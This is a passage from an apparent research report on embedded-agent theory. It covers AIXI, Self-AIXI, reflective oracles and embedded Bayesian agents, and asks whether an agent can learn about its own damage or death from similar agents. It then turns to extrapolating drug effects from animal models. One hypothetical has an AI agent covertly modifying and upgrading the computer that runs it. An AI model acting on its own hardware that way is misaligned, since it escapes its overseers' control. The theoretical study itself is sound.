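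AIXI has to learn about its environment, and surviving makes it more confident that it is safe. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to a risky environment, in which it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step, and a safe one that is otherwise the same. Its estimate of the risk at the next step is 5 per cent. After it has survived 22 steps, the risky environment has only a tenth of the weight of the safe one, and the estimate is below 1 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that the risky environment can only lose weight relative to its safe counterpart, and that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, hardly any agent will live long enough to get near that limit. Like Thomas's survivors, the agent is right to count its survival as evidence of safety, but the only event that would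 count as evidence of danger is its own death, and it can't learn from that.

The same work also describes a case where AIXI continues to believe that it could die. It can take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff, which is certain death. AIXI never jumps, so it sees the same things whether a jump would be safe or deadly, and its experience never changes the relative probability of the two environments. It becomes sure that it will live, but not that it would survive a jump.

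Bensinger says that AIXI might expect to go on seeing the laboratory after the anvil falls, or to see better without a dirty lens, but that it will implicitly treat death as impossible. That last claim is too strong if missing probability represents death, because AIXI can then give death a positive probability and act to avoid it. The theorems don't establish that AIXI would expect an anvil in particular to kill it. They also assume that the true environment is among those AIXI considers, which is false of any world that computes AIXI exactly.

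Wyeth and Hutter question this interpretation, which Hutter helped propose. They argue that it is just as natural to read the missing 10 per cent as ignorance. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop making predictions, because no algorithm can identify and remove them all. When one stops, this may show only that it has nothing more to contribute. In the example above, the first percept could then have any probability between 60 and 70 per cent, and the second between 30 and 40. They know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

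### Agents that watch one another

The clearest test of whether AIXI can learn from others is to give it stand-ins that are just like itself. Bensinger claims that two physically identical agents of this kind could never fully understand each other, and that neither could directly infer anything about its own computations from the other's.

The commenter matheist asked why the two agents couldn't recognise each other to some extent. Each could have a smiling face that lights up whenever it gets a reward, study itself in a mirror, and then meet the other. Another commenter, cromulented, replied that this would not teach an agent about its own death, because an agent that sees its twin destroyed keeps receiving percepts, and the destruction is just one of them.

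In response, matheist proposed a stronger test. Several AIXItl agents live in one room for years, with cameras, mirrors and sockets through which they can read each other's observations and rewards. Each agent has to explain its own stream of percepts and the very similar streams of the others. The shortest program that does this might compute the agent the same way it computes the others. When an anvil then crushes one agent, the others plug into it, read garbage, and conclude that they should avoid anvils.

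This answers much of cromulented's objection. An agent doesn't need to experience the end of its own percepts if one rule about anvils and sensors applies to every agent in the room, including itself. If the rule takes 200 bits, a program that uses it for all the agents can be about 200 bits shorter than one that needs a separate rule of the same length for the observer. The agents also don't need to simulate each other's calculations to learn what a crushed sensor transmits.

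But the agents would learn less about their choices than about their sensors. An agent's programs have to predict what the other agents do, but they take the agent's own actions as inputs. The agent can therefore improve its predictions by learning how the others choose, but not by learning that it chooses in the same way. If one agent went into the booth and began pressing buttons at random, the others could learn to expect this of any agent they were watching, but none would have a comparable reason to expect it of itself.

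Another commenter, itaibn0, gave an example without twins. A single AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Whenever a machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or do anything there. After a few such losses, it can predict what will happen if it loses all of them. AIXI therefore seems able to deal sensibly with something very close to death. itaibn0 limited the claim to destruction, and allowed that AIXI might still behave irrationally about other changes, such as someone cutting the cables between the machines.

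### A computer whose outputs match AIXI's

AIXI might also discover the machine that runs it without recognising it as such. In an example by the commenter dankane, AIXI notices that the outputs of a large computer, BRAIN, almost always match its own, and suspects that its actions affect the world only through BRAIN. It tests this by making a trivial change to BRAIN, so that BRAIN's output will differ from its own at some moment when the difference doesn't matter. Satisfied that it is right, AIXI starts to improve BRAIN's hardware.

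Bensinger found this scenario reasonable, but said that AIXI would regard BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. AIXI would not expect any change to BRAIN to destroy AIXI's own inputs, outputs or calculations, or to affect AIXI in a way it had never experienced. People are more careful with an object they think is themselves than with one they think is a useful toy. In reply, dankane said that AIXI would expect destroying BRAIN to stop AIXI's outputs from affecting its inputs, which seemed reason enough to be careful.

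That would be a good reason not to crush BRAIN, but it helps less with subtler changes. If BRAIN is the computer that runs AIXI, the proposed test may not work, because a change to the part that chooses actions will also change what AIXI remembers choosing. AIXI may then see no difference between its own output and BRAIN's, and might conclude that the change was harmless. AIXI would notice a change to the wires beyond that part, because the robot would do something other than what AIXI remembers choosing.

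This report has only a second-hand account of Hutter's view, from a comment Wyeth wrote in about 2023. Wyeth said he had discussed the problem with Hutter, but didn't claim to know how Hutter would respond to Bensinger's dialogue. As Wyeth understood him, Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of itself by watching itself act through its own camera, just as a person writing can read the words and see the hand that holds the pen. AIXI may not find a pattern in its actions, but it will find patterns in their visible results, and so build up a model of its hardware. The model might leave out the part that produces and stores the actions, which in a person includes much of what a hallucinogen affects.

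## Formal agents that predict themselves together with the world

Several theorists have designed agents that, unlike AIXI, have hypotheses about their own choices. For Bensinger's argument, the important property of each design is whether the agent changes its beliefs about itself when it gets evidence about another agent. That depends partly on what its hypotheses describe, but more on its prior.

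Take the booth with the magnetic field again. Suppose the field scrambles some circuit designs and not others, and a robot gives any design a 50 per cent chance of being vulnerable. The robot also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it has the same design as a second robot. If their designs differ, the vulnerability of one is no evidence about the other. The robot's prior is then:

| | Second robot vulnerable | Second robot safe |
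|---|---|---|
| **First robot vulnerable** | 45% | 5% |
| **First robot safe** | 5% | 45% |

The 45 per cent at the top left is made up of 40 per cent for the robots sharing a vulnerable design and 5 per cent for their having different designs that are both vulnerable. The second robot goes into the booth and comes out scrambled, which eliminates the right-hand column. Of the 50 per cent that remains, 45 percentage points are in the top row, so the first robot's forecast for itself rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

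An independent prior would put 25 per cent in every cell. Each robot would still have a 50 per cent chance of being vulnerable, but eliminating a column would leave 25 out of 50, so the forecast would stay at 50 per cent. With the scores used earlier, the robot should go in if the forecast is 50 per cent but stay outside if it is 90 per cent. It gets 3 points for going in, plus 10 from the button game if its circuits survive or about 5 if they don't. At 50 per cent, going in is worth 10.5 points, more than the 10 it would get by staying outside. At 90 per cent, going in is worth only 8.5.

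### Hypotheses that contain the agent's equals

An agent can't learn that it shares a design with others unless some of its hypotheses describe agents like it. AIXI lacks such hypotheses because no program computes its choices, and adding them one at a time doesn't work. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues explain why with an example of two players, each with a list of policies the other might be following. Player 1 works out her best policy, which isn't on player 2's list, so he adds it. This changes his beliefs and therefore his best policy, which may now be missing from her list. If she adds it, her best policy changes again. The players need lists that already contain the best policies of players who use those lists.

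Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. A learner has a grain of truth if its prior gives the true hypothesis positive probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all the players in a repeated game meet this condition, they learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own policy. But the proof assumes the condition, which is hard to satisfy when the players consider many policies.

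Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to satisfy it. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. An oracle for ordinary programs can't predict machines that consult the oracle itself, so one would normally need a stronger oracle for those machines, then a stronger one still, and so on. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult that same oracle. Each question asks whether the probability that a certain machine outputs 1 is greater than some number *p*. For a machine that is sure to output 0 or 1, the rules are:

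- If the probability is above *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below *p*, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule deals with the defiant agent, which does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. One such machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 50 per cent, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But if it answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer in that case. The machine can therefore learn the probability of each output without learning which one it will produce. Fallenstein and her colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for all machines at once.

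An agent can use the oracle to measure any such probability. If the true figure is 70 per cent, the oracle answers yes for 1/2, no for 3/4, yes for 5/8 and yes for 11/16, so four questions narrow the range to between 69 and 75 per cent. To choose between two actions, the agent needs only one question. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

where *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks whether this probability is above one half. Suppose action 0 earns $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 earns $15, with a utility of 0.75. The formula gives 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. The same method works when the utilities depend on other agents that are asking the oracle about this one. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two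 coins match and the other wins if they don't, each shows heads half the time.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extended the approach to agents like AIXI that learn about an unknown environment. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that any Bayesian agent of this kind has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore think people may underrate this "reflective AIXI", since one could get better and better approximations by running it for longer. Its serious limitation, in their view, is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

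One of Bensinger's reasons for thinking that AIXI can't learn about itself from others is that AIXI is missing from its own hypothesis space. Reflective oracles remove this reason, but they don't make an agent apply to itself what it learns about its equals. When Fallenstein and colleagues' agent compares two actions, it works out what would happen if the output of its decision-making part were replaced with a 0 or a 1 while the other agents chose as before. Reflective AIXI also takes its own actions as inputs. It can model a twin exactly and predict every button the twin will press after leaving the booth, but it makes no predictions about its own presses that this knowledge could change.

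### Self-AIXI and its two separate mixtures

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that does make this forecast. Like AIXI, it has a mixture of possible environments, but it also has a mixture of policies that it might be running. A policy gains weight when it gave a high probability to the action that Self-AIXI took. To choose an action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward of each available one, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its mixture of policies predicts, and picks the action with the highest.

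Self-AIXI plans only one step, whereas AIXI plans every later step. Self-AIXI improves because it always chooses an action that is, by its own estimate, at least as good as the action its self-model predicts. That choice becomes part of the history, and the self-model learns to predict such choices, so the next improvement starts from a better baseline. When Catt and his colleagues compared computable approximations of the two agents, Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

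Self-AIXI handles the booth better than AIXI does. If Self-AIXI predicts that it will press buttons at random after going in, it expects 5 points from the game instead of 10. AIXI could account for the damage only by treating it as a loss of control over the robot.

The question is what could lead Self-AIXI to make this prediction. Catt and colleagues leave the choice of priors open but keep the two mixtures separate. Wyeth and Hutter write the resulting prior for a policy π and an environment ν as

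$$P(\pi,\nu)=2^{-K(\pi)}\times 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the policy or the environment. Multiplying the two weights makes the policy and the environment independent. After the agent has taken actions *a* and received percepts *e*, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\pi,\nu \mid a,e)\;\propto\;\left[2^{-K(\pi)}\,\pi(a\,\|\,e)\right]\times\left[2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e\,\|\,a)\right]$$

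The first bracket contains the policy's prior weight and the probability it gave to the agent's actions, given the percepts before each one. The second contains the environment's prior weight and the probability it gave to the percepts, given the actions. Nothing in one bracket affects the other. Self-AIXI sees other robots through its percepts, so when a thousand of them come out of the booth scrambled, only the weights of environments change, which puts Self-AIXI in the same position as the robot with 25 per cent in every cell.

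Self-AIXI's forecast of its own actions can still depend on what it has seen, because policies take percepts as inputs. One policy in the mixture might be "press the right button, but press at random after entering a booth that has scrambled others", and another might be "always press the right button". Self-AIXI has never entered the booth, so both policies have predicted the same actions. Watching the other robots therefore hasn't changed the policies' relative weight, which is still the one set by the prior.

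Catt and his colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's if two conditions hold. First, the agent's own policy must be among those it considers, which is the grain of truth problem again. Second, taking one unusual action must not make the agent expect to fall much further short of the best possible reward than its usual action would. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a version that meets the first condition. Catt and his colleagues conjectured that the second condition holds outside a few exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by showing that, for some choices of universal machine, Self-AIXI with a Solomonoff prior never converges to the best policy.

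Kim and Lee (2026) dropped the second condition in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. They proved that a Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random can come arbitrarily close to optimal performance if it has a grain of truth. Random actions solve the mathematical problem because they make the agent test beliefs it would otherwise never test. They are less suitable for a robot beside the booth, because some of them will take it inside.

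Kim and Lee also introduced AIQI, an agent that models neither the environment nor its own policy. Its hypotheses directly predict how much reward will follow each action over a fixed number of steps, and the agent updates their weights only when it can calculate the reward it received. Watching other robots therefore doesn't change the weights. As with Self-AIXI, a single hypothesis may take the agent's observations as input, but the prior has to favour that hypothesis before the agent goes in.

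### One series of actions and percepts

The most direct way to avoid independence is to use a Solomonoff prior to predict actions and percepts as one series. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that does this joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that prints an action, then a percept, and so on. For each possible next action, joint AIXI computes which percepts the mixture predicts given the history and that action. It then plans ahead to maximize reward, as AIXI does.

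In joint AIXI, an action changes the weights just as a percept does, because programs that predicted the action gain weight relative to those that didn't. A single program also has to account for both the agent's own button presses and those it sees other robots make. A program that specifies one circuit design and uses it for both robots can be much shorter than one that specifies two. Evidence about the second robot can therefore change the forecast for the first, as it did when there was an 80 per cent chance of a shared design.

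Joint AIXI's own choices don't come from any of the programs in its mixture. It chooses by comparing expected rewards across the whole mixture, which is harder to compute than any program in it. The usual proofs that a Solomonoff inductor learns don't apply to a history containing such choices, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

The example is the echoing environment mentioned earlier, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and gets back the same digit as its reward. If the program for copying a digit takes 10 bits, AIXI gives the whole series of percepts a probability of at least about 1 in 1,000, however long the series gets, so it can't keep being surprised. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. For some series of actions that no program can compute, the probability it gives to the percepts sinks towards zero, and it never becomes permanently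 confident that the echo will continue.

Wyeth and Hutter then show that a small change, normalisation, removes the failure. As with AIXI, the probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the next symbol may add up to less than 100 per cent. Normalisation scales them up so that they total 100 per cent. For example, probabilities of 60 per cent for a 0 and 20 per cent for a 1 become 75 and 25 per cent. Joint AIXI then learns any deterministic environment, whoever chooses the actions. The probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 100 per cent as the interaction goes on. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments involving chance, but this is an open problem.

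Normalisation doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong digits. Since the normalised agent becomes sure of the right digit, the original agent must also come to regard the wrong one as negligible by comparison. Its remaining doubt is therefore all missing probability. If missing probability represents death, joint AIXI keeps returning to the belief that it may be about to die, in an environment that only repeats digits. This favours Wyeth and Hutter's suggestion that the missing probability may only represent ignorance. But an agent that normalises it away can no longer use it to expect its percepts to stop, and needs some other way to represent its own death.

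Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture, which turns each program into an environment before combining them, so only percepts change the weights. It gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives it, so it can't fail on the echo as joint AIXI does. Its programs still contain predictions of the agent's actions. An agent could presumably find the programs that best predict other robots and then look up what those programs predict about the agent itself, although Wyeth and Hutter don't use the mixture this way.

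### Hypotheses about whole universes

The embedded Bayesian agents that Meulemans and his colleagues introduced in November 2025 also predict actions and percepts with a single mixture of hypotheses. Each hypothesis, called a "universe", gives probabilities for the agent's next action after any history and for the next percept after any action. The agent updates its beliefs about the universes after each action it takes and again after each percept it receives. If the true universe has positive prior probability, the agent's predictions of its actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities.

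Unlike joint AIXI, these agents can satisfy that condition. Meulemans and his colleagues offer two constructions, one using reflective oracles and the other using their own reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers queries about its own predictions, including predictions about universes whose inhabitants consult it. The constructions differ in how they treat the probability that a machine runs forever without outputting anything. A reflective oracle has to assign every machine a probability of outputting 1, so it divides this missing probability arbitrarily between 0 and 1. The inductor leaves it unassigned, and one can interpret it as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. The drawback is a limit on how often a machine may consult the inductor, so agents that use it can only approximate the best plan.

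To measure how far a prior connects an agent with its surroundings, Meulemans and his colleagues define the degree of functional similarity between a policy and an environment as

$$S=\log_2\frac{P(\pi,\nu)}{P(\pi)\,P(\nu)}$$

*S* is positive when the prior makes this combination of policy and environment, which includes any other agents, more likely than it would be if the two were independent. In the table of two robots, let the first robot's response to the field stand for the policy and the second's for the environment. Each matching combination has a probability of 45 per cent instead of 25, so *S* is 0.85 bits, while each mismatch has 5 per cent instead of 25, so *S* is −2.32 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the two robots. It measures how much learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other.

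Meulemans and his colleagues prove that if *S* is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. So besides including itself in its hypotheses, an agent needs a prior that connects what it is like with what other things are like.

They give two reasons to expect such connections. Agents may have a common origin, like organisms with shared genes or AI systems built from the same model, or may have separately arrived at the same solution to the same problem. Both reasons also support the similarity premise for people and mice, whose brains have a common ancestry and have to solve many of the same problems.

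A connected prior improves predictions on average but makes some of them worse. After the second robot comes out scrambled, the first gives a 90 per cent probability to being vulnerable itself. Its logarithmic loss is 0.15 bits if it is vulnerable and 3.32 bits if it isn't, while an agent with the independent prior loses 1 bit either way. If the connected prior is accurate, the first robot's average loss is 0.47 bits, about half as much. Meulemans and his colleagues prove more generally that an agent using the connected prior predicts at least as well as one that ignores the connections, when results are averaged over universes according to that prior. The proof doesn't guarantee this for an agent that has misjudged how similar it is to others.

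### Why a Solomonoff prior connects similar agents

The main theorem about functional similarity is that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes policies and environments statistically dependent, whichever universal machine is used to measure program length. Their mutual information is therefore positive. The functional similarity between a policy and an environment can also be arbitrarily large.

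The reason is that programs can reuse their parts. Suppose a robot's decision rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the rest of the world takes 500. A universe that contains two robots with unrelated rules takes about 2,500 bits. If the second robot has the same rule as the first, the program can store the rule once, and needs perhaps 20 more bits to use it twice, so it takes about 1,520. The policy alone takes 1,000 bits and the environment alone takes 1,500, which gives a functional similarity of roughly

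$$1{,}000+1{,}500-1{,}520=980 \text{ bits}$$

The prior therefore makes the universe with the shared rule about 2^980 times as likely as it would be if the robots' rules were independent. Under Self-AIXI's prior, a universe with two copies of the rule takes 2,500 bits to describe, the same as one with two unrelated rules of the same length.

The theorem supports Bensinger's view that an agent can learn about itself from others, but it doesn't establish how much any particular agent will learn. Meulemans and his colleagues call the family of universes in their proof "contrived", because they built each policy and environment around the same computation. They then extend the result to other programs that share parts, as long as those parts can be recovered from the whole program's behavior. The theorem guarantees that some policies and environments are strongly connected, but a person and a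 mouse may not be among them. The strength of their connection depends on how much shorter it is to describe the two together than separately, and nobody has calculated this for brains.

Robots with similar decision rules may also differ in ways that matter for a given prediction. Two robots might follow exactly the same rule, one with magnetic memory and the other with optical memory. They would press the same buttons until they entered the booth, where the field might scramble only one of them. A program that describes only their ordinary behaviour would not distinguish them, so the agent would need evidence about their hardware.

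### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A connected prior affects what an agent chooses as well as what it predicts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

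Suppose a player thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other player will make the same choice as she does, because they reason in similar ways. She can expect 1.8 points if she cooperates and 1.2 if she defects. Cooperating has the higher expected score whenever the probability of a match is above 75 per cent. Evidential decision theory therefore favours cooperating here, because it recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Her choice doesn't cause the other player's, so causal decision theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy of herself.

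Embedded Bayesian agents follow evidential decision theory. Meulemans and his colleagues argue that causal decision theory suits an agent that can intervene from outside the system it models. An embedded agent's deliberation is one of the events in its universe, and in their view it would be artificial to ignore what that event reveals about others.

One can accept Bensinger's argument without accepting this. Bensinger uses evidence about other agents to learn about oneself, whereas the player in the Prisoner's Dilemma infers somebody else's choice from her own. A causal decision theorist can agree that he resembles other people, expect a drug to affect him as it affected them, and still defect against his copy.

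Evidential reasoning can also mislead an agent about a drug. At the festival described earlier, people who took the hallucinogen panicked more often only because more of them had missed a night's sleep. An agent that knew only how often each group panicked, and treated its own choice as evidence, would conclude that it was more likely to panic if it took the drug. If it knew that it had slept well, it would expect the same low risk whether or not it took the drug. The agent makes this error only when its choice is evidence of something it doesn't already know about itself.

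An embedded agent may also regard any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. It will then keep to its habits and never find out that it is wrong. Meulemans and his colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some prior beliefs would make that policy look best to the agent.

The booth example shows how planning can undo what an embedded agent has learned about itself. The agents in this family differ in how many of their own choices they optimise. A one-step planner, like Self-AIXI, optimises only its present action and relies on its self-model to predict the rest. A three-step planner optimises the present action and the next two. The fully optimising agent plans every step and ignores its self-model. Suppose each agent has watched the second robot and now assigns a 90 per cent probability to its own circuits being scrambled if it goes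 in. Staying outside is worth 10 points, and the agents' definitions imply the following values for going in.

| Planner | Button presses it optimises | Expected points from going in | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | None | 8.5 | Stays out |
| Two-step | The first | 9.3 | Stays out |
| Three-step | The first two | 10.2 | Goes in |
| Fully optimising | All ten | 13 | Goes in |

The three-step planner mistakenly assumes that it will press the right button in the first two rounds, although it has good reason to think it will be pressing at random by then. It also mistakenly counts these imagined correct presses as evidence that its circuits have survived, which lowers its estimated probability of damage from 90 to 69 per cent for the remaining eight rounds. The fully optimising agent repeats AIXI's original error. It has a self-model that predicts the damage, but doesn't use it to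 plan.

In this example, the agent that plans least makes the best decision. An agent that planned further ahead could avoid the error by optimising only the later choices it expects to still control. To do this, it would need to distinguish actions it will choose from movements its damaged circuits will produce. An embedded Bayesian agent's hypotheses assign probabilities to actions without making that distinction.

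### Memory, hardware and the world's tape

The designs that predict their own behaviour predict their actions and perceptions, but not what will happen to the memory that records them or to the calculation that updates their beliefs. Suppose a drug would erase an agent's memory of the past hour. A hypothesis about a whole universe can predict that the agent will afterwards act as if the hour had never happened. But the theory assumes that the agent always updates on its complete and correct history. After taking the drug, the agent would update on a history with an hour missing, and it would have no hypothesis that its record might be incomplete.

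Interpreting missing probability as the end of the universe covers only the most extreme case. An agent that loses its memory, or whose beliefs change at random, still acts and perceives. Most of Bensinger's examples of drugs and brain damage are of this kind.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone to the opposite extreme in 2012. They proposed several degrees of embeddedness, and in the most thorough, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world, with no protected memory or separate place to think. Such an agent might consist of four bits, two that record what it last saw and two that encode its rule for acting. If the world flips one of the first two, the agent has a false memory but the same rule, and if it flips one of the last two, the agent has a correct memory but a different rule. If something overwrites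 all four, the agent is gone, though the tape still has bits in its place. In this model, being crushed by an anvil and taking a hallucinogen are the same kind of event, because both change the agent's bits.

The model therefore allows for every kind of damage that the others leave out. Wyeth and Hutter agree it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It doesn't require the agent's bits to encode beliefs, let alone beliefs that change when the agent sees what happens to others. Someone who chose the bits well might produce an agent that learns from surrogates, but Soares's objection still applies, because that person would have to settle in advance how far the agent resembles the other things in its world.

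Infra-Bayesian physicalism comes closer to combining the two approaches. Its agent has beliefs and looks for its own code in a physical world, but the agent has to know that code exactly. To learn about a new drug from mice, an agent would need hypotheses in which the same laws govern the cells that store its memories and the corresponding cells in a mouse. It would also need a way to keep reasoning when it suspected that its own cells had changed.

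## When results from animals and simulated brains carry over

An agent may believe that the same laws govern its own cells and a mouse's without knowing how similarly the two respond. It can compare itself with mice in harmless trials, but the earlier calculation of similarity assumed that those trials help predict the result of the dangerous one. A mouse and a person could react alike to caffeine, cold and loud noises but differently to a hallucinogen. Researchers who test drugs on animals face the same difficulty, which philosophers and statisticians study as the problem of extrapolation.

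### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this "simple induction" in his book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy oddly makes extrapolation easiest to justify when one knows least, because someone who knows nothing about mice or their own brain knows of no differences between them.

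To do better, an agent has to find out whether the relevant mechanism is the same in itself as in the animal or simulated brain. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks criticised animal experiments in 1996 on the grounds that this is circular, and Steel named the problem the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates it with a simple causal chain. Suppose that in mice a drug X causes a change Z in the brain, and Z causes memory loss, Y. To confirm that the agent has the same mechanism, one might have to establish that X causes Z in the agent and that Z causes Y. But establishing both would already show that the drug causes memory loss in the agent, without the results from mice.

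Surrogates may still be useful despite the circle, but only when the agent knows enough about itself to justify relying on the mice and too little to predict the drug's effect without them. Common ancestry provides some of this knowledge, though it helps less in predicting the response to a newly invented compound.

### Comparing only some of the steps

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out each stage of the mechanism in the surrogate. They then compare the surrogate with the target only at the stages where a significant difference is likely. The best stage to compare is a late one through which every effect of the cause must pass. If the drug changes that stage in the target as it does in the surrogate, differences at earlier stages haven't blocked its effect.

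His main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces on stored food. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People who had eaten aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and feeding people aflatoxins to settle the matter would have been unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase is similar in all three, though fastest in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxify the products very effectively, while rats and humans don't. In rats, a product binds to the DNA of liver cells, which then develop unusually many mutations of one type, and the same type appeared in human cells in a dish. On this question the rat is the better model for humans, although rats are much more closely related to mice than to us.

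An agent considering a hallucinogen could have a laboratory test how quickly a sample of its liver cells breaks the drug down, then grow neurons from its skin cells and check whether the drug activates their receptors. Neither test would show what the agent would see after taking the drug, but together the results would give it some reason to rely on surrogates, such as animals or simulated brains, for effects these tests don't measure.

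One limit of this method is that the agent has to know that every effect passes through the stage it compares. If the drug also acts on the agent by a second route that mice lack, the comparison will miss that effect, and ruling out a second route requires knowing a lot about the agent. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether even the aflatoxin research escaped the circle.

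The method also establishes only that a cause matters, not how much. Human cells formed more complexes of aflatoxin and DNA than rat cells did, but Trott observes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living rats, which may account for some of the difference. This makes it harder to treat the risk to rats as a lower bound on the risk to humans.

Khosrowi's own objection bears most directly on Bensinger's argument. He distinguishes attributive extrapolation, which looks for the cause of something that has already happened to the target, from predictive extrapolation, which concerns a cause the target has never encountered. The aflatoxin research was attributive, since people had been eating the poison for years and researchers had records of their cancers. Khosrowi contrasts it with a programme that gives out free bed nets against malaria. Suppose the programme worked in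 one region because people hung the nets over their beds. In a region where nobody has ever had a net, researchers can't tell from any amount of health data whether people would hang the nets up or fish with them.

Bensinger's agent is in the second position, because it wants to predict a change it has never undergone. Its medical records could be complete and still contain nothing about how its brain responds to this drug. Somebody would have to give the agent the drug to see whether the drug's influence reaches a late stage in the living agent. For bed nets, Khosrowi suggests two ways round this problem, which are exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide and asking people what they would do with a net. The first corresponds to testing the agent's liver cells. The second is less useful here, because the agent can't say how its receptors would respond to a new molecule.

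Steel also warns about interventions that alter the mechanism used to predict their effects. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first almost everybody gained. But with two crops, landowners had to harvest quickly, so they began to rent machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, and no longer had a reason to keep workers loyal with feasts and bonuses. A drug can similarly change the brain, which may adapt to repeated doses until the tenth no longer acts as the first did. Surrogates have an advantage over theory here, because an agent that plans to take the drug for a month can give it to mice for a month and let their brains adapt too.

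### Reweighting an experiment

Statisticians have made the conditions for extrapolation more exact. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually list threats to extrapolation and seldom state the assumptions that would permit it. Listing threats looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism. They call a causal effect transportable if it can be calculated for a target population by combining experiments on a different population with observations of the target.

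In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the effect in New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group, and the asterisk marks the target population. *do*(*x*) means that an experimenter gives people the treatment, rather than observing that they have taken it. The first factor on the right comes from the trial in Los Angeles, and the second is the share of New Yorkers in each age group. The formula weights each group's result by the group's share of the target population.

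The same formula works for a single agent if *P*\*(*z*) is the probability that the agent's value of the factor is *z*. Suppose a drug causes memory loss in some surrogates, and the risk depends on how quickly the liver clears the drug from the blood.

| Clearance | Risk of memory loss in the experiment | Share of surrogates | Agent's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 75% | 10% |
| Fast | 20% | 25% | 90% |

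Of the surrogates, 75 per cent clear the drug slowly and have a risk of 0.8, and 25 per cent clear it quickly and have a risk of 0.2, so their overall risk is 65 per cent. A genetic test gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of clearing drugs quickly, so its own risk is 10 per cent of 0.8 plus 90 per cent of 0.2, or 26 per cent. The agent needed both the surrogate results and the test, which has nothing to do with memory, to get this figure. It avoids circular reasoning, provided that it would respond as surrogates with the same clearance do.

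The formula also requires that the treatment doesn't change *z*. If the risk depends on blood pressure after the dose, the agent needs to know what its blood pressure would be on the drug, because its ordinary blood pressure gives the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim show that one can sometimes get the right weights by observing members of the target population who already take the treatment, but an agent that has never taken the drug has no such observations of itself.

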